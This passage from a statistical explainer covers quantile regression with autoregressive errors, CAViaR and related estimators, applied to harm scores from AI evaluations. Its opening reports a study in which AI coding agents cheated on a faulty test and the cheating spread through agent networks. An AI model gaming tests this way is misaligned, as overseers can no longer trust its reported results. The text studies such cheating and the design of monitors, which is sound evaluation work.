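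The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the influence of a single neighbour. In networks with warnings, agents were less likely to cheat and also less likely to have a cheating neighbour, which widens the gap even without copying. Seeing honest neighbours fail also had an effect, as in a separate experiment where 14% of agents cheated when six honest teammates had failed the test and none did when the record was empty. The team experiments are better evidence for copying because Vaid decided what each agent saw.

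The problem mattered at least as much as the neighbours. On a second problem, the networks produced 3,055 submissions with no cheating, even though each network again had an agent that always cheated. Suppose half of all problems led to cheating in 30% of submissions and the other half led to none. Two submissions on the same problem would then have a correlation of 0.18, so thousands of agents working on one problem would give less information about the overall cheating rate than six agents on separate problems.

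Contagion of this kind would also affect the upper tail of scores on a capability test. Code that cheats passes all the visible tests, so a successful cheat would produce a group of top scores in one network and perhaps none in the next. However, all of Vaid's tasks were programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid started the network experiment with a planted cheater. How often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use is unknown.

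Evaluators can prevent such dependence by testing each agent in isolation. Vaid argues against relying on isolated tests, because a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat often in a team. If agents share their work, the evaluator has to treat each network as a cluster. The 2,292 agents Vaid measured in networks then form only 12 clusters, and a more precise estimate would require more networks and more problems, not larger networks.

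## How does quantile regression with autoregressive errors work?

If errors carry over from one run to the next, an evaluator can estimate the carry-over together with the effects of the test conditions. Janson and Rajaratnam, in *A Methodology for Robust Multiproxy Paleoclimate Reconstructions*, do this with a linear quantile regression whose errors follow an autoregressive model:

y_t = x_t′β + u_t

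u_t = φ_1u_(t−1) + … + φ_qu_(t−q) + ε_t

The order q is the number of earlier errors that affect the current one. The innovations ε_t are i.i.d. and their τ-quantile is zero, but their distribution can otherwise have any shape.

With q = 1, the next-run quantile, which is the τ-quantile of the next score given its test conditions and the earlier runs, is x_t′β + φu_(t−1). Suppose x_t′β is 40 for an adversarial prompt, φ is 0.5, and the last run scored 16 points above its own fitted level. The next-run quantile is then 40 + 0.5 × 16 = 48. When τ is not 0.5, 40 is generally not the marginal quantile.

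In *Quantile autoregression* (Koenker and Xiao, 2006), the weights on past values vary with a random variable, so the past can change the spread and shape of the next value's distribution as well as its level. Janson and Rajaratnam's model instead keeps the weights constant and focuses on the covariates.

### Why the objective is not convex

For q = 1, the task is to choose β and φ to minimise

Σ ρ_τ(y_t − φy_(t−1) − (x_t − φx_(t−1))′β)

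over all runs from the second onwards. If φ were known, this would be an ordinary quantile regression of y_t − φy_(t−1) on x_t − φx_(t−1). If β were known, it would be an ordinary quantile regression of each error on the one before. Estimating both together is harder because β and φ multiply each other.

A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The product φβ fails this test because it equals −1 at both φ = 1, β = −1 and φ = −1, β = 1, but 0 halfway between them. Janson and Rajaratnam prove that the whole objective is not convex under a mild condition on the covariates. Away from the kinks, the loss is linear in φ and in each coefficient separately, so the only second derivative that can be nonzero is the mixed one, S. The matrix of second derivatives for φ and one coefficient therefore has zeros on its diagonal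 and S in the other two places, which gives it eigenvalues S and −S. One of these is negative, so the surface curves downwards in some direction.

The problem appears even in tiny datasets. Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0, the covariate equals 1 only in the third run, and τ is 0.5. With the intercept and φ chosen to minimize the total absolute error at each slope, the total is 0.75 for a slope of −0.5, 1.00 for −1 and 1.17 for −1.5. The total at −1 is higher than the average of the other two, 0.96, so the surface is non-convex. A search that only moves downhill on such a surface can stop at a point that isn't the lowest.

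### The algorithm

Janson and Rajaratnam call their algorithm QUARTS, for "quantile regression with time series errors". It alternates between the two easier problems:

1. Fit β by ordinary quantile regression, as if there were no carry-over.
2. Compute the errors y_t − x_t′β, and regress each one on the q errors before it to estimate φ. This step also uses quantile regression at the same τ, not least squares.
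3. Use φ and the current errors to predict the carry-over into each run, subtract it from the score, and refit β to the adjusted scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β and φ stop changing.

The first q runs have no complete history, so the fits leave them out, but their errors still help to predict later ones.

The following invented series of seven harm scores comes from an AR(1) model with φ = 0.5 and a median level of 20 for ordinary prompts and 40 for adversarial ones. Seven scores are far too few to estimate a tail quantile, so this example estimates the median (τ = 0.5).

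| Run | Prompt | Score | Error, first pass | Predicted carry-over | Adjusted score | Error, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 36 | 18 | – | – | 17.5 |
| 2 | Adversarial | 52 | 6 | 4.5 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Adversarial | 46 | 0 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 24 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 5.5 |
| 5 | Adversarial | 38 | −8 | 1.5 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 16 | −2 | −2 | 18 | −2.5 |
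| 7 | Ordinary | 18 | 0 | −0.5 | 18.5 | −0.5 |

In the first pass, the medians of runs 2 to 7 are 18 for ordinary prompts and 46 for adversarial ones. Subtracting these medians gives the first column of errors. Setting φ to 0.25 minimises the total absolute difference between each error and φ times the previous error.

The second pass first predicts the carry-over. Run 1 had an error of 18, so the algorithm attributes 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 points of run 2's score to that error. Once it subtracts all the carry-overs, the medians are 18.5 and 44.5, and the new errors give φ = 0.38. Both levels and φ have moved towards their true values.

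### What convergence does and doesn't guarantee

The estimates settle after seven passes, with levels of 20.3 and 39.1 and φ = 0.54. But a step doesn't always lower the total check loss. In the fifth pass, refitting the levels raises it from 6.03 to 6.23. This can happen because QUARTS holds the carry-over fixed when it refits β, even though the earlier errors also depend on β. An exact step would use x_t − φx_(t−1) as the covariates instead of x_t alone.

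Janson and Rajaratnam describe QUARTS as a form of block coordinate descent, which minimises a joint objective over each group of parameters in turn. They cite a theorem by Paul Tseng that such methods can converge only to stationary points, where no small step improves the objective to first order. The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as published, because its β step doesn't minimise the joint objective. Even a stationary point need not be the overall minimum.

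In the example, the result depends on the starting values. QUARTS ends with a total check loss of 5.64, but if it had started from levels of 18.6 and 37 with φ = 0.6, it would have stayed there, with a lower loss of 5.48. An evaluator should therefore try several starting values and compare the losses. With hundreds of runs, the loss surface is smoother, so these accidental stopping points should matter less.

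Convergence can also be slow. Once φ is about right, each pass multiplies the remaining error in the intercept by φ. Reducing that error tenfold takes four passes when φ = 0.5 but 22 when φ = 0.9, so stopping after a few passes could leave the intercept badly wrong.

The shortcut in the β step also affects precision. A converged QUARTS fit makes the exceedance terms τ − 1[ε_t ≤ 0] uncorrelated with x_t, while the exact minimum makes them uncorrelated with x_t − φx_(t−1). If the covariates are independent of the innovations, the true coefficients satisfy both conditions on average, so either method can recover them from a long series, but the standard errors can differ. The next table continues the earlier comparison of 0.95 quantiles for ordinary and adversarial prompts, with 1,000 Gaussian AR(1) scores, φ = 0.5 and an effect that shifts all scores equally. The figures come from large-sample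 formulas and are in standard deviations of the score.

| Order of prompts | Ordinary quantile regression | QUARTS, converged | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary prompts first | 0.174 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Random | 0.134 | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Alternating | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Modelling the carry-over helps when the prompt type changes often, because the previous error then helps predict the current one. It makes the estimate worse when all the ordinary prompts come first, because the autoregressive model then estimates the difference in levels from the innovations and divides by 1 − φ, which doubles any mistake. Ordinary quantile regression does better in that case because exceedances of a high quantile are less correlated than the scores.

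### Choosing the order

QUARTS requires a value for q in advance. Janson and Rajaratnam start with q = 0, fit the model and check whether the innovations are still correlated over time. If so, they raise q by one and repeat. For this check, they use the correlations at each distance, with and without the part that shorter distances explain, and the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations at several distances into one statistic. Each test uses a 5% significance level.

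Passing these tests doesn't prove that the innovations are independent. With 150 observations, the sample correlation between neighbours has to exceed about 0.16 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.1, the test would detect it only 23% of the time. The tests can also miss clustered exceedances, so for a tail quantile the evaluator should apply them to the exceedance indicators too.

### How the uncertainty bands work

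The estimates themselves require no particular distribution for the innovations, but the uncertainty bands do. Janson and Rajaratnam use a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new data from the fitted model:

1. Fit the model and compute its innovations.
2. Choose a distribution that resembles them, such as a Gaussian, and draw a new set of independent innovations from it.
3. Build a new series of errors with the fitted φ, and add x_t′β to get new scores.
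4. Run QUARTS on the new scores and store the estimates.
5. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results as the band.

A nonparametric version resamples the fitted innovations instead of drawing them from a Gaussian. In both versions, each simulated series keeps the carry-over between runs, which resampling individual runs would destroy. Both keep the order q fixed, so the bands don't include uncertainty about how many earlier errors matter.

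The spread of the refitted β and φ gives bands for the coefficients. If the previous scores are known, a band for the next-run quantile only has to account for uncertainty in the coefficients. If they aren't, the simulation also has to generate the earlier errors. A band for a future score must also include that run's own innovation.

These bands can have very different widths. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs under constant conditions, φ is 0.5, and the innovations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 points. For τ = 0.5, the 95% bands would be approximately as follows.

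| Quantity | Band |
|---|---|
| The fitted median level | ±1.6 points |
| The median of the next run, after a score near the fitted level | ±0.8 |
| The median of a run far ahead, with the preceding score unknown | ±11.4 |
| The next score, after a score near the fitted level | ±19.6 |
| The score of a run far ahead | ±22.7 |

More runs would narrow the first two bands but hardly change the others. A report that gives only "a 95% band" could therefore mislead by a factor of more than ten.

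### Correcting the spread of the innovations

The fitted innovations are smaller than the true ones because QUARTS fits the coefficients to make them small. A simulation that used their standard deviation would produce bands that were too narrow. In their climate data, Janson and Rajaratnam divided the years into ten consecutive blocks. Random groups would have broken up the sequence that the autoregressive part needs. They fitted the model to nine blocks at a time, calculated the standard deviation of the innovations in the block left out, and averaged the ten results. This raised the standard deviation by 17%, from 0.111 to 0.130 °C.

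Janson and Rajaratnam acknowledge that the correction is incomplete, because they chose the number of predictors and the order q using all the data. The correction also measures each block's innovations around that block's own mean, so the standard deviation would not include a constant error, such as predicting a whole block half a degree too warm.

Widening the simulated innovations causes a further problem at high quantiles. Suppose the innovations are Gaussian with a 0.95 quantile of zero, and the evaluator increases their standard deviation by 17% without moving their mean. The 0.95 quantile then rises by 0.28 of the original standard deviation, which violates the model's assumption that this quantile is zero. The evaluator has to shift the simulated innovations down by the same amount. This problem does not arise at the median, because widening a Gaussian around its mean leaves its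 median unchanged.

### A thousand years of temperatures

Janson and Rajaratnam applied the method to the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere. Thermometer records begin in 1850, so they estimated earlier temperatures from *proxies*, natural records such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. They used the 79 proxies that reach back to the year 998. To avoid fitting 79 coefficients to about 150 years of data, they condensed the proxies into *principal components*, weighted combinations that capture as much of the proxies' shared variation as possible.

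The model without carry-over used 13 components, but its innovations were clearly correlated. With AR(1) errors, the method selected nine components, and the tests found no remaining correlation. The reconstruction estimates each year's median temperature (τ = 0.5) and has the "hockey stick" shape of many earlier reconstructions, with a sharp rise at the end.

The comparison method, *generalised least squares* (GLS), fits the conditional mean and also allows for autoregressive errors. The table gives the average width of the 95% prediction intervals for the years before 1850.

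| Method | Components | Order of the errors | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUARTS at the median | 9 | AR(1) | 0.61 °C |
| GLS, settings chosen by the same procedure | 3 | AR(2) | 0.91 °C |
| GLS, settings copied from QUARTS | 9 | AR(1) | 0.70 °C |

The difference between 0.91 and 0.61 °C overstates the benefit of replacing the mean with the median. Giving GLS the same settings as QUARTS removes 0.21 of the 0.30 °C, leaving the QUARTS intervals 0.09 °C (13%) narrower. Median regression's lower sensitivity to outliers may explain the remaining difference, since a test rejected a Gaussian distribution for the innovations (p = 0.02). The bands still assumed Gaussian innovations, but this made little difference, since resampling the fitted innovations changed the QUARTS width by only 0.01 °C.

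A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value as often as it should. Janson and Rajaratnam report that, for both methods, the intervals contained slightly more than 95% of the temperatures used to fit the models. They expected this because they had widened the innovations to correct for overfitting. They don't report coverage for years left out of the fit. They did leave out blocks of years to choose the number of components and correct the spread, but they supplied the true errors of neighbouring years, which aren't available when reconstructing the distant past.

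The 0.61 °C intervals could therefore be more precise than the GLS intervals or too narrow. This can't be checked for the years before 1850, because no hemispheric thermometer average exists for them. But it would have been possible to hide several decades of the modern record, predict them from the proxies alone and count how many fell inside the intervals. The intervals also assume that the proxies always responded to temperature as they did after 1850.

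The 95% applies to each year separately. Innovations with a standard deviation of 0.130 °C are enough by themselves to make the interval for a single year 0.51 °C wide. A band with a 95% chance of containing all 850 or so years at once would have to be far wider than 0.61 °C.

With this method, 43 of the 79 proxies also had significant coefficients at the 5% level, compared with 17 for GLS and 32 for GLS with matched settings. However, all 79 coefficients come from the same nine components (three in the first GLS model), so these are not 43 separate discoveries.

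### Away from the median

In a second analysis, Janson and Rajaratnam used 784 tree-ring series to estimate the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles of temperature from 1761 onwards. All five models had AR(1) errors. The fitted quantiles generally stayed in the right order, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

After 1850, the bands became wider towards the extremes, as expected. Before 1850, all the bands were much wider because the preceding temperatures were unknown. Unexpectedly, the bands for the 0.1 and 0.25 quantiles in this period were narrower than those for the median and the upper quantiles. Janson and Rajaratnam do not explain this. The two lower quantiles used nine components each and the others only four or five, so the comparison reflects different models as well as different parts of the distribution.

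The highest quantile was 0.9, and about 15 of the roughly 150 measured temperatures would exceed it. This is weak evidence for using the method at 0.95 and no evidence for using it at 0.99.

### Later estimators

Several later methods address the same kind of data. *Variable selection in quantile regression when the models have autoregressive errors* (Lim and Oh, 2014) studies which covariates to keep. *Improving Estimations in Quantile Regression Model with Autoregressive Errors* (Yüzbaşı, Asar and colleagues, 2017) combines a fit that uses all covariates with one that uses only some of them. Its pretest estimator chooses the smaller model unless a test finds that the extra covariates matter. Its shrinkage estimators move the full model's estimate part of the way towards the smaller model's.

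Neither kind of estimator models the carry-over. In simulations with 50 training observations, five irrelevant covariates out of eight, and φ = 0.5, shrinkage reduced the prediction error at τ = 0.75 from 0.210 to 0.144. The gain came from giving less weight to the irrelevant covariates, and the smaller model had an even lower error, 0.066. Yüzbaşı and colleagues also analysed weekly deaths in Los Angeles, but they judged estimates of the 0.75 quantile by average absolute error, which favours predictions close to the median.

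*R-estimation in a Linear Model with Autoregressive Errors* (Jurečková, Koul and Picek, 2026) presents the newest estimator. It replaces the errors' ranks with scores that already allow for the autoregression, so the user does not have to supply φ. For each candidate β, it fits a quantile autoregression to the errors. A run scores 1 if its error lies above the fitted quantile and 0 if it lies below. The estimator then chooses the β that minimises the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its score minus the average score.

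This criterion is not convex, although Jurečková and colleagues state that it is, so the main difficulty with QUARTS remains. By the duality theorem of linear programming, its value at any β equals the smallest total check loss that an autoregression can achieve on the errors from that β. It is therefore the same objective as before, with φ already optimised, so the four-score example above is a counterexample to convexity.

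They also give a formula for the estimator's large-sample precision. It implies errors 29% smaller than those of ordinary median regression when the innovations are Gaussian, φ = 0.7 and the covariates are unrelated across observations. Their simulations used these conditions with 100 observations, but the typical error for the first slope was 0.493 with either method. The formula implies about 0.125 for the new estimator, and the corresponding figure for ordinary median regression is about 0.175. The simulations don't confirm the predicted gain, and errors this large don't fit the stated design. The simulations also covered only the median, and the theorem excludes heavy-tailed innovations.

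Bayesian versions treat β and φ as random quantities and estimate their distribution given the data. This requires a probability model for the innovations, usually the *asymmetric Laplace distribution*, whose density is proportional to e^(−ρ_τ(ε)/b) for a scale b. The coefficients that maximise the likelihood under this distribution also minimise the check loss. *Fully Bayesian L1/2-penalized linear quantile regression analysis with autoregressive errors* (2020) adds penalties that pull weak regression and autoregressive coefficients towards zero, and applies the method to household electricity use.

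*Bayesian Estimation of Regression Quantiles in the Presence of Autocorrelated Errors* (Adewole and Fasoranbaku, 2020) first removes the carry-over from both the scores and the covariates, whereas QUARTS removes it only from the scores. The paper applies its method to Nigerian economic growth from 1985 to 2018 and reports a smaller mean squared error than a non-Bayesian method at all 19 quantiles tested. This doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, because the true coefficients are unknown for real data. With 34 annual observations, fewer than two would normally lie above the 0.95 quantile.

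The method uses the asymmetric Laplace distribution only to obtain the estimates, and the spread of the resulting posterior distribution can be badly wrong. For 1,000 independent Gaussian scores and little prior information, the posterior would give the 0.95 quantile a standard error of about 0.032 standard deviations of the score, when the correct figure is 0.067. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true quantile only about 65% of the time. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) describes adjusted standard errors for independent and clustered observations. It also lists common software that uses the asymmetric Laplace distribution, including the R packages brms and bayesQR and a Stata command, so evaluators who use these programs need to check which standard errors they report.

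## Which quantile does the autoregressive model estimate?

The model with autoregressive errors estimates the next-run quantile, x_t′β + φu_(t−1), which depends on how the previous run went. A statement about a system's overall risk usually needs the marginal quantile instead. The fitted level x_t′β is easily mistaken for the marginal quantile because it depends only on the test conditions, but in general it is neither quantile. *A Methodology for Robust Multiproxy Paleoclimate Reconstructions* makes this mistake easier by writing the formula as a quantile given x_t alone, though it adds in the text that the formula also depends on earlier data.

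### A Gaussian example

Suppose that test conditions never change and that scores follow

y_t − μ = 0.5(y_(t−1) − μ) + η_t

where μ is the mean score and η_t is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let τ be 0.95, so that the 0.95 quantile of η_t is 1.645.

The scores have a marginal variance of 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.333 and a standard deviation of 1.155, so their marginal quantile is μ + 1.645 × 1.155, or μ + 1.90.

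Once the previous score is known, only η_t is random, so the next run's quantile is μ + 0.5(y_(t−1) − μ) + 1.645. After a run at the mean, this is μ + 1.645, and after a run 2 above the mean, it is μ + 2.645.

In the quantile model, the same scores are y_t = b + u_t, with u_t = 0.5u_(t−1) + ε_t. The innovation ε_t must have a 0.95 quantile of zero, so it equals η_t − 1.645. Replacing each u with y − b gives a 0.95 quantile for the next run of 0.5b + 0.5y_(t−1). This must equal the true quantile, 0.5μ + 0.5y_(t−1) + 1.645, so the intercept b is μ + 3.29. The intercept is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 99.8th percentile of the scores.

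| Quantity at τ = 0.95 | Value | Share of all runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-run quantile after an average run | μ + 1.645 | 7.7% |
| Marginal quantile | μ + 1.90 | 5.0% |
| Next-run quantile after a run 2 above the mean | μ + 2.645 | 1.1% |
| Fitted intercept | μ + 3.29 | 0.2% |

The intercept is the level that scores would approach if every η_t equaled its 0.95 quantile. After a run with an average score, the next three scores would be 1.645, 2.47 and 2.88 above the mean, and later ones would approach 3.29. Such a streak is very unlikely, so few runs score that high.

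For Gaussian scores in general, the intercept is √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) times as far above the mean as the marginal quantile.

| φ | Intercept, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 0 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.01 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 4.93 | About 1 in 2.5 million |

An evaluator who reported the intercept as the 0.95 quantile of harm scores would therefore overstate the risk when φ is positive and understate it when φ is negative.

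The intercept is also hard to estimate in the tail, because any error in φ there shifts the intercept too. With 1,000 runs, φ = 0.5 and innovations with a standard deviation of 10 points, its 95% band is about ±7.9 points at τ = 0.95, compared with ±1.6 at the median. Ordinary quantile regression would estimate the marginal 0.95 quantile from the same runs to within 2.0 points.

At the median, the gap between the intercept and the marginal quantile vanishes if the innovations are symmetric around zero. Each error is a weighted sum of independent innovations, so it is also symmetric around zero. Its median is therefore zero, and x_t′β is the marginal median. Janson and Rajaratnam's main temperature reconstruction uses the median, so the gap affects it only to the extent that the innovations are skewed.

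Harm scores are often skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. If η_t instead followed an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has a long upper tail, the fitted median level for φ = 0.5 would be only the 35th percentile of the scores.

### Recovering the marginal quantile

An evaluator can recover the marginal quantile by simulating the fitted model. The evaluator draws a long series of innovations from the fitted ones, builds up the errors with the estimated φ, discards the first hundred or so, and takes the 0.95 quantile of the rest. In the Gaussian example this quantile is −1.39, and adding it to the intercept, μ + 3.29, gives μ + 1.90. With 100,000 simulated runs, the simulation adds an error of only about 0.01. Because the errors in this model do not depend on the test conditions, the same −1.39 is added to every x_t′β.

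The innovations must keep their mean, which is −1.645 here. An evaluator who centred them on zero, as regression software usually does, would get μ + 5.19.

Carrying forward an average error instead of simulating also gives the wrong answer. Janson and Rajaratnam do this in their point estimates for years without thermometer readings. Far from the known data, such an estimate approaches the average of the next-run quantiles. In the Gaussian example, that average is μ + 1.645, which 7.7% of runs would exceed.

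Ordinary quantile regression gives the marginal quantile without simulation, so simulation is more useful for questions about several runs together, such as how high the worst score in a session of 20 runs is likely to be.

### Why slopes cannot differ between the middle and the tail

If the innovations are i.i.d. and independent of the covariates, the model also gives each test condition the same coefficient at every τ. Moving from the median to the 0.95 quantile subtracts the same constant from every innovation, so that their 0.95 quantile is zero instead of their median. The intercept absorbs this constant, and the covariate coefficients and the carry-over φ do not change.

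*Some novel aspects of quantile regression* (2023) derives the equivalent result for a series that depends only on its own past. Earlier values shift the whole distribution of the next one, and only the intercept varies with τ.

If adversarial prompts raise the median harm score by 25 points in such a model, they must also raise the 0.99 quantile by 25 points. But evaluators often choose quantile regression because they suspect that a condition widens the tail, which the model rules out. For example, two prompt types can't have the same median score but different spreads under this model.

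Separate fits at several quantiles will still produce different slopes, but if the assumptions hold, the differences are only estimation error. Janson and Rajaratnam present describing the whole distribution as an advantage of their method, but under their own assumptions the true coefficients would be the same in all five of their tree-ring models. If the true coefficients differ, the i.i.d. assumption is false and the uncertainty bands that rely on it are invalid.

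### What a weaker assumption preserves

Suppose the innovation's τ-quantile is zero given the current test conditions and everything that happened earlier, but the rest of its distribution may change from run to run. Engle and Manganelli (2004) study nonlinear quantile models under this assumption in *CAViaR*, and the model with autoregressive errors has the form they consider.

The next-run quantile is still x_t′β + φu_(t−1). Under technical conditions, the coefficients that minimise the check loss still approach their true values as the number of runs grows. The exceedances are independent because each has a probability of 1 − τ whatever came before. The standard errors therefore need no covariances between runs, but they must allow the density near the quantile to vary. Engle and Manganelli estimate the part that depends on that density from the runs whose scores fall within a narrow band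 around the fitted quantile.

The bootstrap fails because it draws all innovations from one pool. For example, with 500 ordinary and 500 adversarial prompts, standard deviations of 5 and 10, and no carry-over for simplicity, the correct standard errors of the two 0.95 quantiles are 0.47 and 0.95 points. A bootstrap that mixes the innovations gives 0.63 for both, so its nominal 95% interval for the adversarial prompts would contain the true quantile only about 81% of the time. Mixing also breaks up any stretches of unusually variable runs. The simulated marginal quantile uses the same pool, so it can be wrong for the same reasons.

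Even the weaker assumption can rarely hold at two quantiles with different slopes. Suppose φ is 0.5 at both the median and the 0.95 quantile, but the coefficient for adversarial prompts is 8 points larger at the 0.95 quantile. Because the model measures the previous run's error from that run's own fitted level, an adversarial prompt would widen the gap between the two conditional quantiles by 8 points in its own run and narrow it by 4 points in the next, which few real systems are likely to do.

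### Letting the carry-over vary by quantile

In the quantile autoregression of Koenker and Xiao, the carry-over itself can differ between quantiles. With one earlier score, the model is

y_t = θ_0(U_t) + θ_1(U_t)y_(t−1)

where U_t is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each run. If the right-hand side rises with U_t, the next-run τ-quantile is θ_0(τ) + θ_1(τ)y_(t−1). Ordinary quantile regression of each score on the one before estimates both coefficients, so the non-convexity of the autoregressive-error model does not arise.

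In an invented example, an agent usually recovers from a harmful action but occasionally goes on to something worse. Its θ_1 might be 0.2 at the median and 0.7 at the 0.95 quantile. A score 10 points higher in one run would then raise the next run's median by 2 points and its 0.95 quantile by 7. The model with a constant φ would raise both by the same amount.

Koenker and Xiao found a pattern of this kind in 699 weekly US gasoline prices. The combined weight on past prices rose from 0.95 at the 0.1 quantile to 1.05 at the 0.9 quantile, and a test rejected equal weights across quantiles. In an ordinary autoregression, a weight above 1 would make the series explode, but here the series can remain stationary if large weights occur only some of the time. For the first-order model, this requires the average squared weight to be below 1.

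Detecting such differences takes a lot of data. In simulations with 100 Gaussian observations, the test at a nominal 5% level rejected constant weights 1% to 29% of the time, depending on how it estimated the density. With a setting that kept this rate near 5%, it detected real differences in only 11% to 53% of series. With 300 observations, it detected them in 39% to 99% of series.

Quantile lines with different slopes must also cross somewhere. Suppose that after the invented agent scores 20, the next run's median is 20 and its 0.95 quantile is 36. This 16-point gap shrinks by half a point for each point the previous score falls, so the lines cross at −12, outside the 0 to 100 scale. If the gap were 8 points, they would cross at 4, and for previous scores below 4 the model would put the 0.95 quantile below the median, which is impossible.

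Galvao, Montes-Rojas and Park (2009), in *Quantile Autoregressive Distributed Lag Model with an Application to House Price Returns*, add covariates and their earlier values, so the slopes and the carry-over can both vary with τ. In their British data, higher interest rates mainly lowered the low quantiles of house-price returns, and shocks were close to permanent only at the highest quantiles.

This extension includes the model with autoregressive errors as a special case. An evaluator would regress y_t on y_(t−1), x_t and x_(t−1). Autoregressive errors require the coefficients on x_(t−1) to equal −φβ, and this restriction makes the fitting problem non-convex. Without it, the problem is again a linear program. If adversarial prompts doubled the standard deviation of a Gaussian η_t and left its mean unchanged, the coefficient on adversarial prompts would be zero at the median but positive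 at the 0.95 quantile.

These coefficients still describe next-run quantiles. To get a marginal quantile, the evaluator can fit the model at many values of τ and then simulate a series of runs, drawing a new U_t for each run and using the coefficients fitted at τ = U_t. The result also depends on the most extreme quantiles, which are the hardest to estimate.

### Modelling the quantile directly: CAViaR

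Banks call a high quantile of their possible losses the *value at risk*. CAViaR, short for "conditional autoregressive value at risk", assumes that the next-run quantile depends on its own previous value. Engle and Manganelli applied it to the lower tail of share returns. For the 0.95 quantile of a harm score, the simplest version would be

q_t = q_(t−1) + γ(h_(t−1) − 0.05)

where q_t is the next-run quantile, γ is a positive constant and h_(t−1) is 1 if the last run was an exceedance and 0 otherwise. With γ = 10, an exceedance raises the quantile by 9.5 points and any other run lowers it by 0.5. It therefore takes 19 ordinary runs to undo one exceedance.

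This version reacts equally to small and large exceedances. Another sets q_t to β_1 + β_2q_(t−1) + β_3|y_(t−1)|, so q_t also depends on the size of the last value. Other versions treat positive and negative values differently, or use squares as a GARCH model does. Because q_(t−1) depends on q_(t−2), and so on back, a model with few parameters can let q_t depend on values from far in the past. These models are harder to fit than a quantile autoregression. Engle and Manganelli tried at least 10,000 random sets of parameters for each model and started their search from the best few.

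They also introduced the *dynamic quantile test*. If a next-run quantile is correct, nothing known before the run can help to predict whether the run will exceed it. The test takes the exceedance indicators minus 1 − τ, puts them in a list h, and checks whether h is related to a table X of possible predictors. For data not used in fitting, the statistic is

h′X(X′X)⁻¹X′h / (τ(1 − τ))

In large samples, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as X has columns. Engle and Manganelli used a constant, the last four exceedance indicators and the quantile forecast as the columns.

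The predictors have to include the forecast because a useless forecast can otherwise pass. For example, a monitor could set the threshold extremely high in a random 95% of runs and extremely low in the rest. Exceedances would then be independent and occur 5% of the time, but anyone who saw the threshold would know almost for certain whether the next run would exceed it.

Engle and Manganelli estimated their models on 2,892 days of returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 share index, then tested them on the next 500 days. For the most extreme 5% of S&P 500 returns, the test rejected three of the four models (p < 0.001), although their exceedance rates of between 5.6% and 6.4% look acceptable. The adaptive model above, in a slightly smoothed form, had 4.6% exceedances and a p-value of 0.024. For the most extreme 1%, it had 1.2% exceedances, close to the target, but the test rejected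 it (p = 0.0035). There were only six exceedances in that case, too few for the test's chi-squared approximation to be very reliable.

The test needs only the forecasts and the scores, so an outside evaluator could check a developer's monitoring thresholds without knowing how the developer set them.

CAViaR does not measure how far scores go beyond the quantile. *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model* (Cai, Tan and He, 2026) adds a second equation for the *expected shortfall*, the average outcome beyond the quantile, and a test of both equations. An evaluator could use such a model if the difference between harm scores of 85 and 100 mattered.

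### Choosing a quantile for an evaluation

Financial risk managers also choose between conditional and unconditional quantiles. *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (McNeil and Frey, 1999) recommends conditional quantiles for risk over the next day or few days, and unconditional ones for a long-term view, such as the size of a daily loss that occurs once in five years. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) similarly associates unconditional quantiles with the capital that regulators require banks to hold, and conditional ones with daily risk monitoring. A release decision resembles setting a capital requirement, which suggests using the unconditional quantile.

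| Evaluation question | Suitable quantile |
|---|---|
| Is the system safe enough to release? | Marginal |
| Do adversarial prompts raise the upper tail over many runs? | Marginal |
| Was the latest run unusual, given the ones before it? | Next-run |
| Should an agent continue after a harmful action? | Next-run |

Next-run quantiles are most useful if somebody can act between runs. A referee warned McNeil and Frey that capital requirements based on conditional quantiles might fluctuate wildly. They replied that a bank that cannot change its capital quickly may still be able to reduce its exposure. The operator of an AI agent could likewise restrict its permissions after a high score. In the Gaussian example, the chance that the next run exceeds the marginal quantile is 2.9% after an average run but 18% after a run that scores 2 above the mean.

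The two quantiles also need different checks. Kiriliouk and Zhou note that tests of an unconditional quantile focus on the share of exceedances over a long period, whereas exceedances of a good conditional quantile should also be independent over time. A correct marginal quantile will usually fail the dynamic quantile test if runs are correlated. In the Gaussian example, neighbouring exceedances have a correlation of 0.20, which 500 runs would normally be enough to detect. Failing the test because of this correlation is not a reason to reject the marginal quantile for a release decision.

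A marginal quantile applies to deployment only if deployed runs depend on one another in the same way as test runs. Suppose the evaluator tests an agent in one long session, but users restart it before every task, so that each run begins as if the previous run's score had been average. The standard deviation of the scores in the example would then fall from 1.155 to 1, and their 0.95 quantile would fall from μ + 1.90 to μ + 1.645.

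A next-run threshold is risky for monitoring because it adapts to bad behaviour. If harm scores drift upwards slowly, a CAViaR threshold can rise with them, and the share of runs that exceed it may stay close to 5%. The operator therefore also needs a fixed limit based on how much harm is acceptable.

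## Do evaluation runs fit the autoregressive assumptions?

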